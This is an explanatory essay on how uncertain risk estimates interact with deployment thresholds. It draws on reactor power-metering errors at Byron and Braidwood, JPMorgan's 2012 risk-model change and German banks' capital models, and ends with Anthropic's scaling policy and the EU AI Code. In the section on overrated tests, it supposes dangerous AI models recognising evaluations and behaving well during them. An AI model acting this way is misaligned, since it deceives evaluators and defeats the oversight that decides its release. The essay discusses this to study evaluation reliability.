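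In mix A, halving every risk lowers the average from 2.6 to 1.3 per cent, and the developer still deploys nothing. Cutting the risks to a third lowers it to 0.87 per cent, so the developer deploys all 100 models, with 0.87 expected accidents. Cutting them to a tenth gives 0.26 expected accidents. As with the test, deployment starts abruptly. When the safeguard divides risk by 2.6, expected accidents jump from 0 to 1, then fall as the safeguard improves further. The developer can deploy all 100 models because the safeguard lowers their average risk, which a test can't do.

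In mix B the developer already deploys every model. Halving the risks cuts expected accidents from 0.68 to 0.34, and the public gets the whole benefit because the developer has no more models to release.

Tests and safeguards also change each other's effects. The table combines them in mix A.

| Safeguard | No test | 90 per cent test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 released, 0 accidents | 50 released, 0.34 accidents |
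| Risks cut to a half | 0 released, 0 accidents | 50 released, 0.17 accidents |
| Risks cut to a third | 100 released, 0.87 accidents | 50 released, 0.11 accidents |
| Risks cut to a tenth | 100 released, 0.26 accidents | 100 released, 0.26 accidents |

Without a safeguard, the default is to withhold the models, and adding the test raises expected accidents from 0 to 0.34 because some models are then deployed. When a safeguard cuts risks to a third, the default becomes deployment, and adding the same test lowers expected accidents from 0.87 to 0.11. When risks are cut to a tenth, even a dangerous model has a risk of only 0.5 per cent, which is below the threshold, so every model is deployed whatever the test result.

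Two improvements can together lead the developer to release models even if neither would alone. With only the 80 per cent test, the models that pass have an average risk of 1.16 per cent. Halving every model's risk without testing leaves an average of 1.3 per cent. Both figures are above the threshold, so the developer releases nothing in either case. With both improvements, the 50 models that pass have an average risk of 0.58 per cent, and the developer releases them. A funder that judged each project separately, and only by whether it changed the developer's decision, would have rejected both.

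In mix A, the safeguard that cuts risks to a tenth allows twice as many models to be released as the 90 per cent test does, with fewer expected accidents. But the safeguard is also a much larger technical achievement than the test, and the arithmetic doesn't include the cost of either, so these results don't settle which kind of work is better.

### When the test misses more than the developer believes

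So far the developer has known how accurate its test is. Now suppose that in mix A it believes the test is 90 per cent accurate, but the test is that accurate only for safe models and catches just 60 per cent of dangerous ones. This could happen if some dangerous models recognise that they are being tested and behave well during the test.

The test then passes 45 safe models and 20 dangerous ones. These 65 models carry an average risk of 1.68 per cent, so deploying them all leads to 1.09 expected accidents. The developer deploys them all because it believes that each carries a risk of 0.68 per cent. If it had known the real catch rate, it would have deployed none. The margin for error is fairly thin, since the average risk of the models that pass is within the one per cent threshold only if the test catches at least 82 per cent of dangerous models.

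The same overrated test does less damage in mix B. It passes 81 safe models and 4 dangerous ones, which gives 0.36 expected accidents. The developer expects 0.21, but without a test the figure would have been 0.68. An overrated test is more dangerous when the developer would not deploy without it than when the developer uses it to screen models it would have deployed anyway.

The developer could notice the problem in mix A from the number of passes. A real 90 per cent test would pass about 50 models, with a standard deviation of 3, so 65 is far more than chance would explain. The extra passes are a warning sign that either the mix contains fewer dangerous models than the developer thought or the test is missing them.

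If the developer trusts the test, it will choose the first explanation. Epidemiologists have a standard formula for working back from test results to the true share of sick people, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review. For this test, it subtracts the share of false alarms the developer expects from the share of models that failed, and divides by 0.8:

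(0.35 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.31

The developer concludes that only 31 of its models are dangerous, when 50 are. It then lowers its estimate for each passing model from 0.68 to 0.43 per cent, about a quarter of the actual figure. If it instead kept believing that 50 models are dangerous, it would infer from the same count that the test catches only 60 per cent of them, and it would stop the release.

The count alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right. To find out, the developer needs to run the test on models it already knows to be safe or dangerous. Edwards and colleagues do the equivalent for a rapid HIV test, using people whose status was known from a more reliable test. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey, 12 tested positive, or 5.3 per cent. Correcting for the test's errors reduces the estimated prevalence to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage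 points. An AI developer will find it harder to collect enough models of known status, especially for dangers that have not yet caused an accident.

More tests help only if they make different mistakes. In mix A, two independent 90 per cent tests would both pass 41 models, with 0.11 expected accidents. If the second test made exactly the same mistakes as the first, 50 models would pass both, and expected accidents would stay at 0.34. A developer that wrongly assumed independence would then put each passing model's risk at 0.26 per cent instead of 0.68.

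Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates how large the effect of this error can be. In one example, a team has 500 versions of a model, only 10 of which are acceptable, and releases those that pass all 12 of its tests. If the correlation between the tests is 0.2, as the team assumes, it can expect to release 0.4 unacceptable versions. If the correlation is actually 0.4, it can expect to release 4.3. The correlation is between the hidden scores behind the verdicts, among versions of the same kind. These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured from any real company's tests.

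Requiring models to pass more tests can compensate for correlation, but the number of tests needed rises steeply. In another of Pollanen's examples, with 100 unacceptable models for every acceptable one, a developer that wants 99 per cent of its released models to be acceptable needs 8 independent tests. It needs 74 if the correlation is 0.3 and 5,182 if it is 0.5. Those 5,182 tests reject more than nine in ten of the acceptable models.

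If the developer in mix A instead believes that a safeguard cuts all risks to a third when it only halves them, the developer releases all 100 models, and the expected total is 1.3 accidents.

### When the estimates are right on average

A developer can exceed its limit even if its estimates have no overall bias. Suppose that all 100 models carry a risk of exactly 2 per cent. The developer doesn't know this, and estimates each model's risk separately by a method that gives 0.8 per cent half the time and 3.2 per cent the other half. The estimates average 2 per cent, so the method is unbiased. The developer trusts the estimates and deploys the 50 models rated at 0.8 per cent. It expects 0.4 accidents from them, but the true expected number is 1.

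The errors don't cancel because the developer deploys only the models whose risk it has underestimated and withholds those whose risk it has overestimated.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens generally when people choose between options by their estimated value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. With three equally good options and independent errors with the same standard deviation, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations. It grows with the number of options, reaching about two standard deviations for 30.

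The curse weakens when the options really differ, because the best-looking one is then more likely to be the best. But it weakens more slowly than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007) report in a correction that the average shortfall is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first published, when the true values are one standard deviation apart.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what was already known about the options, giving less weight to estimates likely to contain large errors. The developer in mixes A and B does this already. If it took a pass on the 90 per cent test at face value, it would put the model's risk at 0.2 per cent, but it also takes into account that half of its models are dangerous, and so arrives at 0.68 per cent. A developer that knew all 100 models carried 2 per cent would ignore the readings and deploy nothing. The correction depends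 on prior estimates that may themselves be wrong, as readers of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the paper, objected.

Repeated testing can also introduce selection. Suppose that in mix A the developer runs the 90 per cent test up to three times on each model, with independent errors, and deploys any model that passes once. Nearly all the safe models pass, but so do 13 or 14 of the dangerous ones. The average risk of the released models is 1.22 per cent, although the developer can truthfully report that each passed a 90 per cent accurate test.

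Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured a similar effect in AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of questions. They measured accuracy at ordinary tasks, not risk, but the selection works the same way. When the systems reused the same 16 questions, the final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions not used in the selection removed the average bias in the reported improvement, though any single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

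## Nuclear reactors that raised their power after better flow measurement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) caps the heat output of every reactor it licenses. In 2000 it changed a rule so that plants with more accurate measurements of their output could apply to raise the cap, although a better meter does not make a reactor safer. At about the same time, four reactors in Illinois began to rely on a new kind of meter that read too low. Their operators sometimes ran them above the licensed limit while the instruments showed output within it.

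### How a plant measures its power

Operators work out a reactor's heat output from the water it boils. Pumps send *feedwater* into the steam generators, where heat from the reactor turns it into steam. Operators multiply the flow of feedwater by the energy each kilogram gains to get the power. If 830 kilograms pass each second and each gains 1.8 megajoules, the reactor is producing about 1,500 megawatts of heat. A flow reading that is 1 per cent too low makes the calculated power 1 per cent too low.

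The control room also has neutron detectors, which respond faster but drift, so operators recalibrate them against the feedwater calculation. An error in the flow reading therefore spreads to the other power instruments.

Most plants have traditionally measured the flow with a venturi, a narrow section of pipe in which water speeds up and its pressure drops. Deposits can build up in the venturi and make it read high. Operators then lower the reactor's power to keep the measured power at 100 per cent, so the plant sells less electricity than its licence allows. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International puts the loss at 0.5 to 3 per cent of output and says it often goes unnoticed because the reading still looks right. Ultrasonic meters aren't affected by this fouling, so they were expected to recover the lost output.

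### The 2 per cent margin

Every US plant must show that its emergency cooling would cope if a pipe broke and the reactor lost its coolant. From 1974, the NRC's standard method for this analysis, Appendix K, required plants to assume that the reactor had been running at 102 per cent of its licensed power before the accident. A reactor whose meter reads 100 per cent may be running slightly above that, and its fuel would then hold more heat when the pipe broke.

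Nobody seems to have recorded why the margin was 2 per cent. *Final Rule* (Travers, 2000), the paper that submitted the rule change to the Commission, describes a search of the original hearing record that found no reason for the figure. The old wording, "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", suggested that the margin might also cover other uncertainties, but the NRC concluded that it covered only errors in measuring power. Plants had never had to show that their own error was within 2 per cent.

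In 1999 the NRC let the owner of Comanche Peak, a Texas plant with an ultrasonic meter, use a smaller margin and raise one reactor's power by 1 per cent. The NRC expected other owners to ask for the same exemption, so it changed the rule for everyone. An owner may now assume less than 102 per cent, though never less than 100, after demonstrating that the lower figure covers the error in the plant's power measurement. The owner must still apply for a licence change before raising power. These increases are always smaller than 2 per cent, and the NRC's *Guidance on the Content of Measurement Uncertainty Recapture Power Uprate Applications* (2002) calls them *measurement uncertainty recapture* power uprates.

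Suppose a reactor has a licence for 1,500 megawatts. Its accident analysis assumes 2 per cent more, or 1,530 megawatts. The owner installs a meter that reduces the error from 2 to 0.4 per cent. The highest licensed power L that the existing analysis still covers is then:

L × 1.004 = 1,530, so L ≈ 1,524

The owner can ask for 24 megawatts more, an increase of 1.6 per cent.

The effect on risk depends on whether the owner uses this room to raise power. Suppose the true power falls within the stated error range 95 per cent of the time. When the old meter reads 1,500 megawatts, there is about a 2.5 per cent chance that the true power is above 1,530. With the new meter and the new limit of 1,524, the chance is still about 2.5 per cent, but the reactor runs 24 megawatts higher on average. If the owner installs the new meter but stays at 1,500, the chance of exceeding 1,530 is practically zero.

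The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, told the NRC that a lower probability of exceeding the analysed power would make plants safer overall. The NRC did not accept this as a general rule. According to Travers's paper, when a plant also raises its power, other factors "may reduce the overall margin of safety", though probably only slightly. So the NRC expected risk compensation and judged the amount acceptable.

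### Why the regulator accepted higher power

The NRC's main reason was that the accident analysis was already very pessimistic in other ways. For example, Appendix K requires plants to add 20 per cent to a standard estimate of the heat fuel gives off after shutdown, and to assume the most damaging single failure in the emergency cooling equipment. The NRC considered these allowances much larger than the 2 per cent for power measurement.

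Experiments since 1974 had also shown that the method was more cautious than its designers knew. It overpredicted the peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit, while a 1 per cent change in reactor power would change that temperature by only about 15 degrees Fahrenheit (8 degrees Celsius). Because the effect was so small, the NRC thought it could safely give up part of the margin for plants with better meters.

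NRC staff estimated that 1 per cent more power would bring the average reactor's owner a net $1 million to $2.7 million a year, before the cost of the upgrade. Owners who didn't want to justify a smaller margin could keep the old 2 per cent.

The Nuclear Energy Institute also proposed that a plant whose measurement error turned out to exceed 2 per cent could offset the excess with cautious assumptions elsewhere in the analysis. The NRC refused, so such a plant would have to correct the problem, for instance by reducing power in the meantime, or redo its whole analysis with a more realistic method.

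### Guard bands

JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, sets out a general theory of such margins. An inspector checking whether a quantity is within its true limit has only a reading that contains some error. She decides by comparing the reading with an *acceptance limit*, which may differ from the true limit. The gap between the two limits is called a *guard band*.

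Wherever she sets the acceptance limit, she can make two mistakes. She may accept something that is over the true limit, which harms the people who rely on it, or reject something that is within it, which costs the producer money. The guide calls the chance of the first mistake the consumer's risk and the chance of the second the producer's risk. Moving the acceptance limit makes one mistake rarer and the other more common, but a better instrument can make both rarer.

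The effect of a better instrument on the acceptance limit depends on who bears the burden of doubt. Suppose the true limit is 100 and the instrument may be off by 2. If the producer bears the burden, the inspector accepts only readings up to 98. An instrument that may be off by only 0.4 loosens that limit to 99.6.

Unlike reactor licensing, police speed checks usually put the burden of proof on the enforcer. Suppose the speed limit is 100 kilometres an hour and officers fine a driver only when they are 99.9 per cent sure he was speeding. If their radar has a standard error of 2 per cent, they have to wait for a reading of about 107. With a standard error of 0.4 per cent, they can fine him at about 101. The better radar makes enforcement stricter because drivers had been getting the benefit of the doubt.

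The reactor rule puts the burden on the producer. The 1,530 megawatts used in the accident analysis serve as the true limit, and the licensed 1,500 megawatts serve as the acceptance limit. This is an upper-bound rule, and the safety margins in some AI rules work the same way.

All these calculations assume that the instrument's stated error is correct. A guard band of 0.4 per cent offers little protection if the meter is actually off by 2.6 per cent.

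### Byron and Braidwood

Exelon operated two nuclear plants in Illinois, Byron and Braidwood, each with two reactors. Both used an ultrasonic flow meter called Crossflow, which Westinghouse marketed. It sends two ultrasonic beams across a water pipe and times how long eddies take to travel from one beam to the other. According to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), the plants began using it in May and June 1999, though Byron's own report dates the installation there to May 2000.

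Both plants used the meter to recover output lost to inaccurate venturis, not to get a higher limit under the new rule, and they kept the full 2 per cent margin in their accident analyses. Engineers divided the Crossflow reading by the venturi reading to get a correction factor, then multiplied later venturi readings by it. With a factor of 0.975, for example, a reactor at 102.6 per cent power according to the uncorrected venturi readings would appear to be at 100 per cent.

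Because the licensed limit didn't change, the plants could do this without the NRC approving each installation. The NRC had approved the meter's design in March 2000, accepting that it could measure flow to within 0.5 per cent or better, depending on the installation. But it had not specifically reviewed how plants used the meter to recover output.

The first sign of trouble was that Byron produced more power than Braidwood. Nobody had expected a difference because the reactors were identical, according to Crane (2004) in *INPO Classifies Overpower Condition as Significant*, a memo to Exelon's staff. NRC's *FOIA/PA-2008-0046* (2008) lists a January 2002 report titled "Unexplained Differences Between Byron & Braidwood". The NRC learned of the discrepancy in late 2002.

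In 2003 Exelon compared Crossflow readings on the four feedwater pipes with a Crossflow reading on the main pipe that feeds them. The four readings should add up to the main-pipe reading. At Braidwood 1 in May they agreed well enough. At Byron 1 in August they differed by 1.572 per cent, more than the 0.70 per cent the test allowed (Kuczynski, 2004, *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow*). Exelon reduced power at both Byron reactors and stopped using the corrections there. Within days it also stopped using the suspect corrections at Braidwood 2.

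Early in 2004, engineers measured Byron's flow with a radioactive tracer in the water. The old venturis proved accurate. The Crossflow meter on the main pipe, which Exelon had treated as reliable in its first estimates, was also reading low, so the reactors had been further over their limits than Exelon first estimated.

| Reactor | Overpower, first estimate (August 2003) | Overpower after the tracer test (2004) |
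|---|---|---|
| Byron 1 | about 1.5% | up to 2.62% |
| Byron 2 | about 0.6% | up to 1.88% |
| Braidwood 1 | none found | over the limit, probably by less than 2% |
| Braidwood 2 | up to 0.8% | over the limit, probably by less than 2% |

The first estimates come from NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 1, 2003* (2003). Crane's memo confirms that all four reactors had exceeded their licensed power. The rough figure for Braidwood comes from an email between NRC officials (Stone, 2004, *Re*), which put the plant below 102 per cent before the final analysis was complete.

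Braidwood 1 had passed the comparison in 2003, and Exelon left its meters in service. In March 2004 the company reported that it too had exceeded its power limit (NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 2, 2004* (2004)). Two meters of the same type can agree because they share an error. The tracer was a better check because it worked on a different principle.

The formula for a developer that expands to its threshold fits Byron 1 closely. Operators correctly followed their instruments and kept the estimated power at the limit, but actual power was as high as 1.026 times the estimate, so it reached 102.6 per cent of the limit. If the estimate had been too high instead, the company would have lost electricity sales, as happens when venturis foul.

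Exelon and Westinghouse first blamed noise, saying that pressure pulses in the pipes had contaminated the ultrasonic signal and made the eddies appear to travel more slowly than they did. After the tracer test, Kuczynski called that explanation incomplete, and Crane wrote in April 2004 that the technical root cause was still unknown. Kuczynski also listed among the causes a "lack of questioning attitude" and the failure to use a diagnostic tool that could have identified the noise.

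At its highest, Byron 1's power had exceeded the 102 per cent that its accident analysis assumed. Westinghouse and Exelon therefore rechecked the analyses at 102.62 per cent plus 2 per cent for measurement error, and found that the plant still met its safety criteria. The NRC rated the violation as having very low safety significance, but found that Exelon had missed several opportunities to discover the problem (King (2006), in *Re*). The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, classed it as a "significant event", meaning one with the potential to reduce safety or reliability appreciably.

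The 2 per cent margin was still in place and absorbed much of the error. If Byron 1 had also raised its licensed limit by 1.6 per cent because of the same meter, the same error would have taken it to about 104.3 per cent of the old limit, while its accident analysis still covered only 102 per cent.

### Fort Calhoun and the other reactors with the same meter

In early 2004, 30 US reactors used Crossflow. Seventeen, including the four in Illinois, used it to recover lost output, and the other 13 had used it to justify a higher licensed limit. *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment*, an undated NRC staff note, reports that the meter had led six plants to exceed their licensed power limits.

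Omaha Public Power District, which owned the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, found the problem before raising power. On 16 January 2004 the NRC approved an increase in the plant's licensed power from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts, the same 1.6 per cent as in the worked example. The owner had promised to finish installing and testing Crossflow before using the increase. The tests showed a small discrepancy in the flow readings, which neither the owner nor Westinghouse could resolve, even after the NRC gave them an extra 90 days.

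On 7 May the owner asked the NRC to restore its old power limit (Omaha Public Power District's *Restoration of Previous Licensed Rated Power Limit* (2004)). The NRC did so a week later, one day before the deadline for putting the increase into effect. According to the letter granting the request (Wang's *Fort Calhoun Station, Unit No. 1* (2004)), the plant had never used the higher limit and had kept measuring its flow with the old instruments. The meter's faults cost the owner some planned revenue, but they didn't cause the reactor to exceed its power limit.

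The owner, Omaha Public Power District, later planned to apply for 1,522 megawatts instead, still using the Crossflow meter. The plan appears in *FCS MUR Uprate*, its slides for a meeting with the NRC. That figure corresponds to a measurement error of 0.5 per cent instead of 0.4, since 1,530 divided by 1.005 is about 1,522.

In September 2007 the NRC suspended its approval of the Crossflow meter for new uses. Its first objection was that Westinghouse assumed a laboratory calibration would hold in a working plant, without recalibrating the meter there or fully analyzing the error (NRC, 2007). The NRC also found too little assurance that the meter stayed within its claimed accuracy over time. It didn't order plants already using the meter to stop, because small errors in power have little effect on the outcome of an accident.

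The NRC had also re-examined the competing ultrasonic meter, made by Caldon, and found its technical basis sound. About ten years after the overpower came to light, Byron and Braidwood received licensed power increases of about 1.6 per cent through better flow measurement, as NS Energy reported. This time they used the Caldon design. The NRC kept the rule of 2000 despite the failure of one instrument, and continued to allow plants to raise their power if they measured flow more accurately.

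### Where the comparison with AI fails

A reactor's heat output is a physical quantity with a definite value. Engineers can compare it with the electricity the plant sells or with the output of an identical neighboring reactor. The risk from an AI system is a probability, mostly of harms that have not happened yet, and two careful assessors may disagree about it without either making a demonstrable mistake.

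Exelon could also settle its doubts with a second method, a tracer test, whose result even Westinghouse accepted. An AI developer can run a second evaluation, but if both evaluations use similar questions on the same model, they may be wrong in the same way, like two Crossflow meters. No check on AI risk works as well as the tracer test. Even with such checks available, Exelon took more than a year and a half to cut the power after the first report of an unexplained difference.

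The limit for reactors also has a much better basis than a threshold for AI. The choice of 2 per cent may have been arbitrary, but the calculation of what happens to fuel when a reactor loses its coolant was based on decades of experiments. When Byron 1 was found to have run at 102.62 per cent, engineers could recalculate the effect on each type of accident and show that it was small. A developer that learns it has underestimated the risk of an AI system by half has no comparable way to calculate how much harm the extra risk could do, or whether its original threshold was low enough to allow for the mistake.

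## JPMorgan's trading limit and the model that halved measured risk

The Crossflow meter read low by accident, but a trading unit at the US bank JPMorgan Chase had a conflict of interest because it developed the model that measured its own risk. The model took effect in January 2012, while the unit's trades were pushing the bank over a risk limit. The new model roughly halved the unit's estimated risk and the bank was back within its limit, but the unit went on to lose about $6 billion. AI developers that design their own safety tests have a similar conflict of interest.

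### Value at risk

*Value at risk*, or VaR, is the daily loss that a portfolio is expected to exceed on only a small, stated share of days. JPMorgan's limit used a 5 per cent share, so a VaR of $100 million meant the bank expected to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 20. VaR doesn't measure how bad such a day could be, so the loss might be $101 million or $1 billion.

One common way to calculate VaR is to take the price changes on, say, 200 past days, apply each day's changes to the current portfolio, and rank the results. The tenth-worst result is the VaR, so anything that makes past price changes look smaller lowers it.

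A limit on VaR works like a fixed deployment threshold. Traders can add positions until the estimated loss reaches the limit. Under JPMorgan's policy, a unit over its limit had to start reducing its exposure immediately unless the managers responsible for the limit approved an exception. A bank over its limit can cut its positions, raise the limit or change the estimate. In January 2012 JPMorgan raised the limit and changed the estimate.

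### The breach and the new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) managed the bank's own investments. Its Synthetic Credit Portfolio consisted of contracts that insure against companies failing to pay their debts. According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the portfolio was meant to offset part of the bank's losses if many borrowers defaulted, and it earned about $2 billion between 2007 and 2011.

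In late 2011 the bank's management told the CIO to reduce its *risk-weighted assets*, a total that weights each holding by its estimated risk. Regulators use this total to set how much capital a bank needs. The obvious way to reduce it was to sell off the insurance the unit had bought. Its traders instead made the portfolio larger by selling insurance on other, financially stronger companies, expecting the two sets of positions to offset each other.

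The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the record of a hearing on the losses, quotes the bank's internal emails from these weeks. By 19 January the whole bank's VaR was over its $125 million limit, and staff traced the increase to the CIO's credit positions. They asked for a temporary exception and said that a new model would soon cut the CIO's VaR by 44 per cent, and Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved the request.

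The CIO had started work on the model in August 2011, before the breach, to prepare for new international capital rules. But the breach gave it a reason to hurry the reviewers. In one January email about the CIO's VaR, an employee advised colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR" (QR was the bank's quantitative research group). Another contained the prediction that "limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday", 30 January, when the bank would first report figures from the new model.

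The limit breaches stopped. The bank's VaR for Friday 27 January was $108 million, $53 million less than the day before, and staff attributed the fall to the new model. On 13 April the bank announced that the CIO's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it revised that average to $129 million, as InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR* reported.

| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
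| CIO, forecast using 18 January data | about $102 million | $57 million |
| CIO, estimate for 26 January | over $115 million | about $76 million |
| Whole bank, 26 and 27 January | $161 million | $108 million |
| CIO, first-quarter average | $129 million | $67 million |

### The errors

The bank's independent Model Review Group approved the model in late January. The group looked mainly at the method and at test results supplied by the CIO, and it relied on the CIO to run the old and new models side by side. In its draft review, the group called the CIO's manual calculation of VaR in spreadsheets error-prone, but it told the CIO to go ahead.

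In early May the bank analysed the model, found errors in how the CIO had implemented it, and went back to the old one. The task force's final report, in January 2013, describes a simple error. To calculate the relative change in a rate, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum instead. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 10/105, or 9.5 per cent, and the spreadsheet would have given 10/210, or 4.8 per cent. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every change calculated this way. The task force thought the error had probably lowered VaR but couldn't tell by how much.

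The old model may have been wrong too. JPMorgan Chase had expected a correct version of the new model to give a lower VaR, and said that the errors lowered it further. If so, the correct first-quarter average was somewhere between $67 million and $129 million. Some of the reduction may have come from better measurement, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much.

### How much the model change mattered

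The CIO's credit positions grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion on 30 March 2012. These are the contracts' face amounts, and the most the unit could lose was far less. In January, an employee wrote in an internal email that the amounts were becoming "scary". The traders had built most of the positions by 23 March, when the CIO's management told them to stop.

By 20 March the unit was reporting a loss of about $275 million for the year. The bank disclosed a $2 billion loss in May, and the total eventually reached about $6 billion.

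JPMorgan's own task force gave the spreadsheet model a secondary part in this loss. *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss* summarises the task force's main explanation as a misguided attempt to reduce risk-weighted assets while staying profitable. The instruction to reduce this estimate of risk had led the traders to take on more actual risk before the new VaR model was in use. The task force also blamed poor trading decisions and weak risk managers who rarely challenged the traders. The portfolio had no limits of its own on size or type of position, although a desk trading credit derivatives in JPMorgan's investment bank did.

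Without the new model, the bank's VaR would probably have stayed above $125 million, and the CIO would have had to shrink its positions or ask for another exception. It might well have got one, since Dimon had already approved one, though he did so when staff were predicting a lower VaR.

The CIO had been over another limit since mid-January. This one capped how much the unit would gain or lose from a small change in the cost of insuring company debt. In February someone at the bank replied to a reminder, "I have no memory of this limit", and added that it needed to be reset anyway. If the VaR limit had kept binding, the unit might have treated it the same way. The model change removed one obstacle to the portfolio's growth, but it was probably not the main cause of the loss.

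The new model made the VaR limit useless as a warning. From 27 January, the bank's VaR was back within its limit, even though the portfolio was growing quickly. A check of all the CIO's limits would still have found breaches.

JPMorgan Chase called the losses an isolated failure. It gave the CIO more detailed limits and told its model reviewers to analyse test results independently instead of relying on the unit that would use the model. In its *Form 8-K* (2013), the bank described the losses as a "serious mistake" and set Dimon's pay for 2012 at $11.5 million, half his 2011 pay.

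### German banks that set their own capital requirements

JPMorgan's staff also expected to gain from changing the models behind the bank's capital requirement. A December 2011 email lists $7 billion of reductions in risk-weighted assets that would come from model changes alone. Data on German lending give a better idea of how common this is than one bank's emails can.

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. International rules set the minimum at 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets. A bank with €8 million of capital can therefore lend €100 million if its loans carry a risk weight of 100 per cent, or €200 million if the weight is 50 per cent. From 2007 Germany let banks calculate these weights from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default, once the supervisor had approved their models. The regulator still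 set the weights for other loans.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied the reform in *The limits of model-based regulation*, using data on individual loans. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the old rules. This comparison matters because the financial crisis began soon after the reform, and a recession makes even honest forecasts of default look too low.

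In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues reported that banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. For a group of borrowers with an estimated default rate of 1 per cent, the actual rate would be 1.5 to 2 per cent. A 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reported that loans made under the model-based system defaulted more often and caused larger losses than other loans, yet had significantly lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the borrowers were riskier, even though the estimates they gave the regulator were too low.

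Large banks were the main users of the new system. The lower weights reduced the capital they needed, and they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues conclude that total credit risk in the banking system rose, although the reform was meant to make banks safer.

The 2022 version found that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it. Honest mistakes would not explain this pattern, although it's possible that the banks with the most to gain were also worse at modelling. A bank can also produce a biased estimate without anyone falsifying a number. If its analysts build five defensible models and management picks the one with the lowest capital requirement, the chosen estimate will tend to be too low. The optimizer's curse has the same cause: the option that looks best is often the one whose value was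 most overestimated, so it tends to disappoint.

Later work suggests that supervision can limit the problem. In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a review of the research, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) say that banks have less room to choose favourable models when their supervisors are more distant from them. They also note that national regulators care about how well their own banks compete abroad, so a regulator may have reasons to accept a low estimate of risk.

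Their preferred remedy is a simpler rule such as a leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, regardless of their estimated risk. A bank can't lower this requirement by changing its risk model. But the rule requires the same capital for a safe loan as for a risky one of the same size, which encourages banks to make the risky loan because it pays more interest. Model-based rules were meant to remove that incentive. The evidence that banks underreported risk is stronger than the case for any particular replacement.

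### Signs of a biased estimate

The timing of JPMorgan's model change should have raised suspicion. The estimate fell by a third in one day, just when the limit was binding, and staff had announced the fall in advance. People have good reason to improve a measurement when a limit depends on it, as the reactor owners did, so the timing doesn't prove anything improper. But a change like this is a good time for someone outside the unit to rerun the calculation.

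Comparing a VaR estimate with actual trading results can also show that it is too low. Losses should exceed a correct VaR on about three of the roughly 62 trading days in a quarter. If the estimate is half what it should be and daily results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed it on about 13 of those days. A bank could detect an error of that size within a few months.

That check works only if the reported losses are accurate, and the CIO's traders also valued their own positions. JPMorgan Chase found evidence that they may have chosen values to avoid showing the full losses. An email in March put the gap between the reported and full losses at $600 million to $800 million. On 10 April the unit first reported a daily loss of $5.7 million and then revised it to $394.7 million, nearly six times the average VaR that the bank announced three days later. The firms on the other side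 of the trades, which had no reason to accept flattering values, disputed the CIO's figures by about $700 million.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also published estimates from other groups at the bank. In March the quantitative research group's model put the portfolio's possible loss in an extreme case at about $6 billion. The reply was that the worst loss at the same confidence level was "far below" $2 billion. The final loss was close to $6 billion, but this was partly luck, because the model was estimating an extreme loss, not forecasting the actual one. In April another group calculated that the CIO would be exposed to $245 million if the cost of insuring company debt rose by 10%, while the CIO's own model gave $145 million.

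The CIO's figure was lower in both comparisons. Honest errors should sometimes make a unit look riskier than it is, so repeated differences in the same direction are a reason to suspect the estimate, even before anyone knows which model is right. Supervisors in Germany could have made a similar check by comparing the default risk that banks reported with the interest they charged.

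## How Anthropic's policy and the EU Code of Practice treat uncertain risk estimates

AI companies also estimate the risk of their own products, and two sets of rules are meant to address the uncertainty in those estimates. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, follows a voluntary policy. Until February 2026, it promised to hold back a model that reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Since then, the policy has mainly required Anthropic to publish its risk assessment. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes release depend on the assessment and requires a margin for error.

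### Capability levels with required safeguards

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, listed capability levels and the safeguards a model needed at each. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, explains that the company would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before Anthropic had the safeguards for it.

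The second version, from October 2024, was a rule-out rule, which required Anthropic to make a positive case that each new model was still far enough from the dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't make that case for Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons. Because stricter safeguards were ready, it could still release the model with them, without having established that the model needed them.

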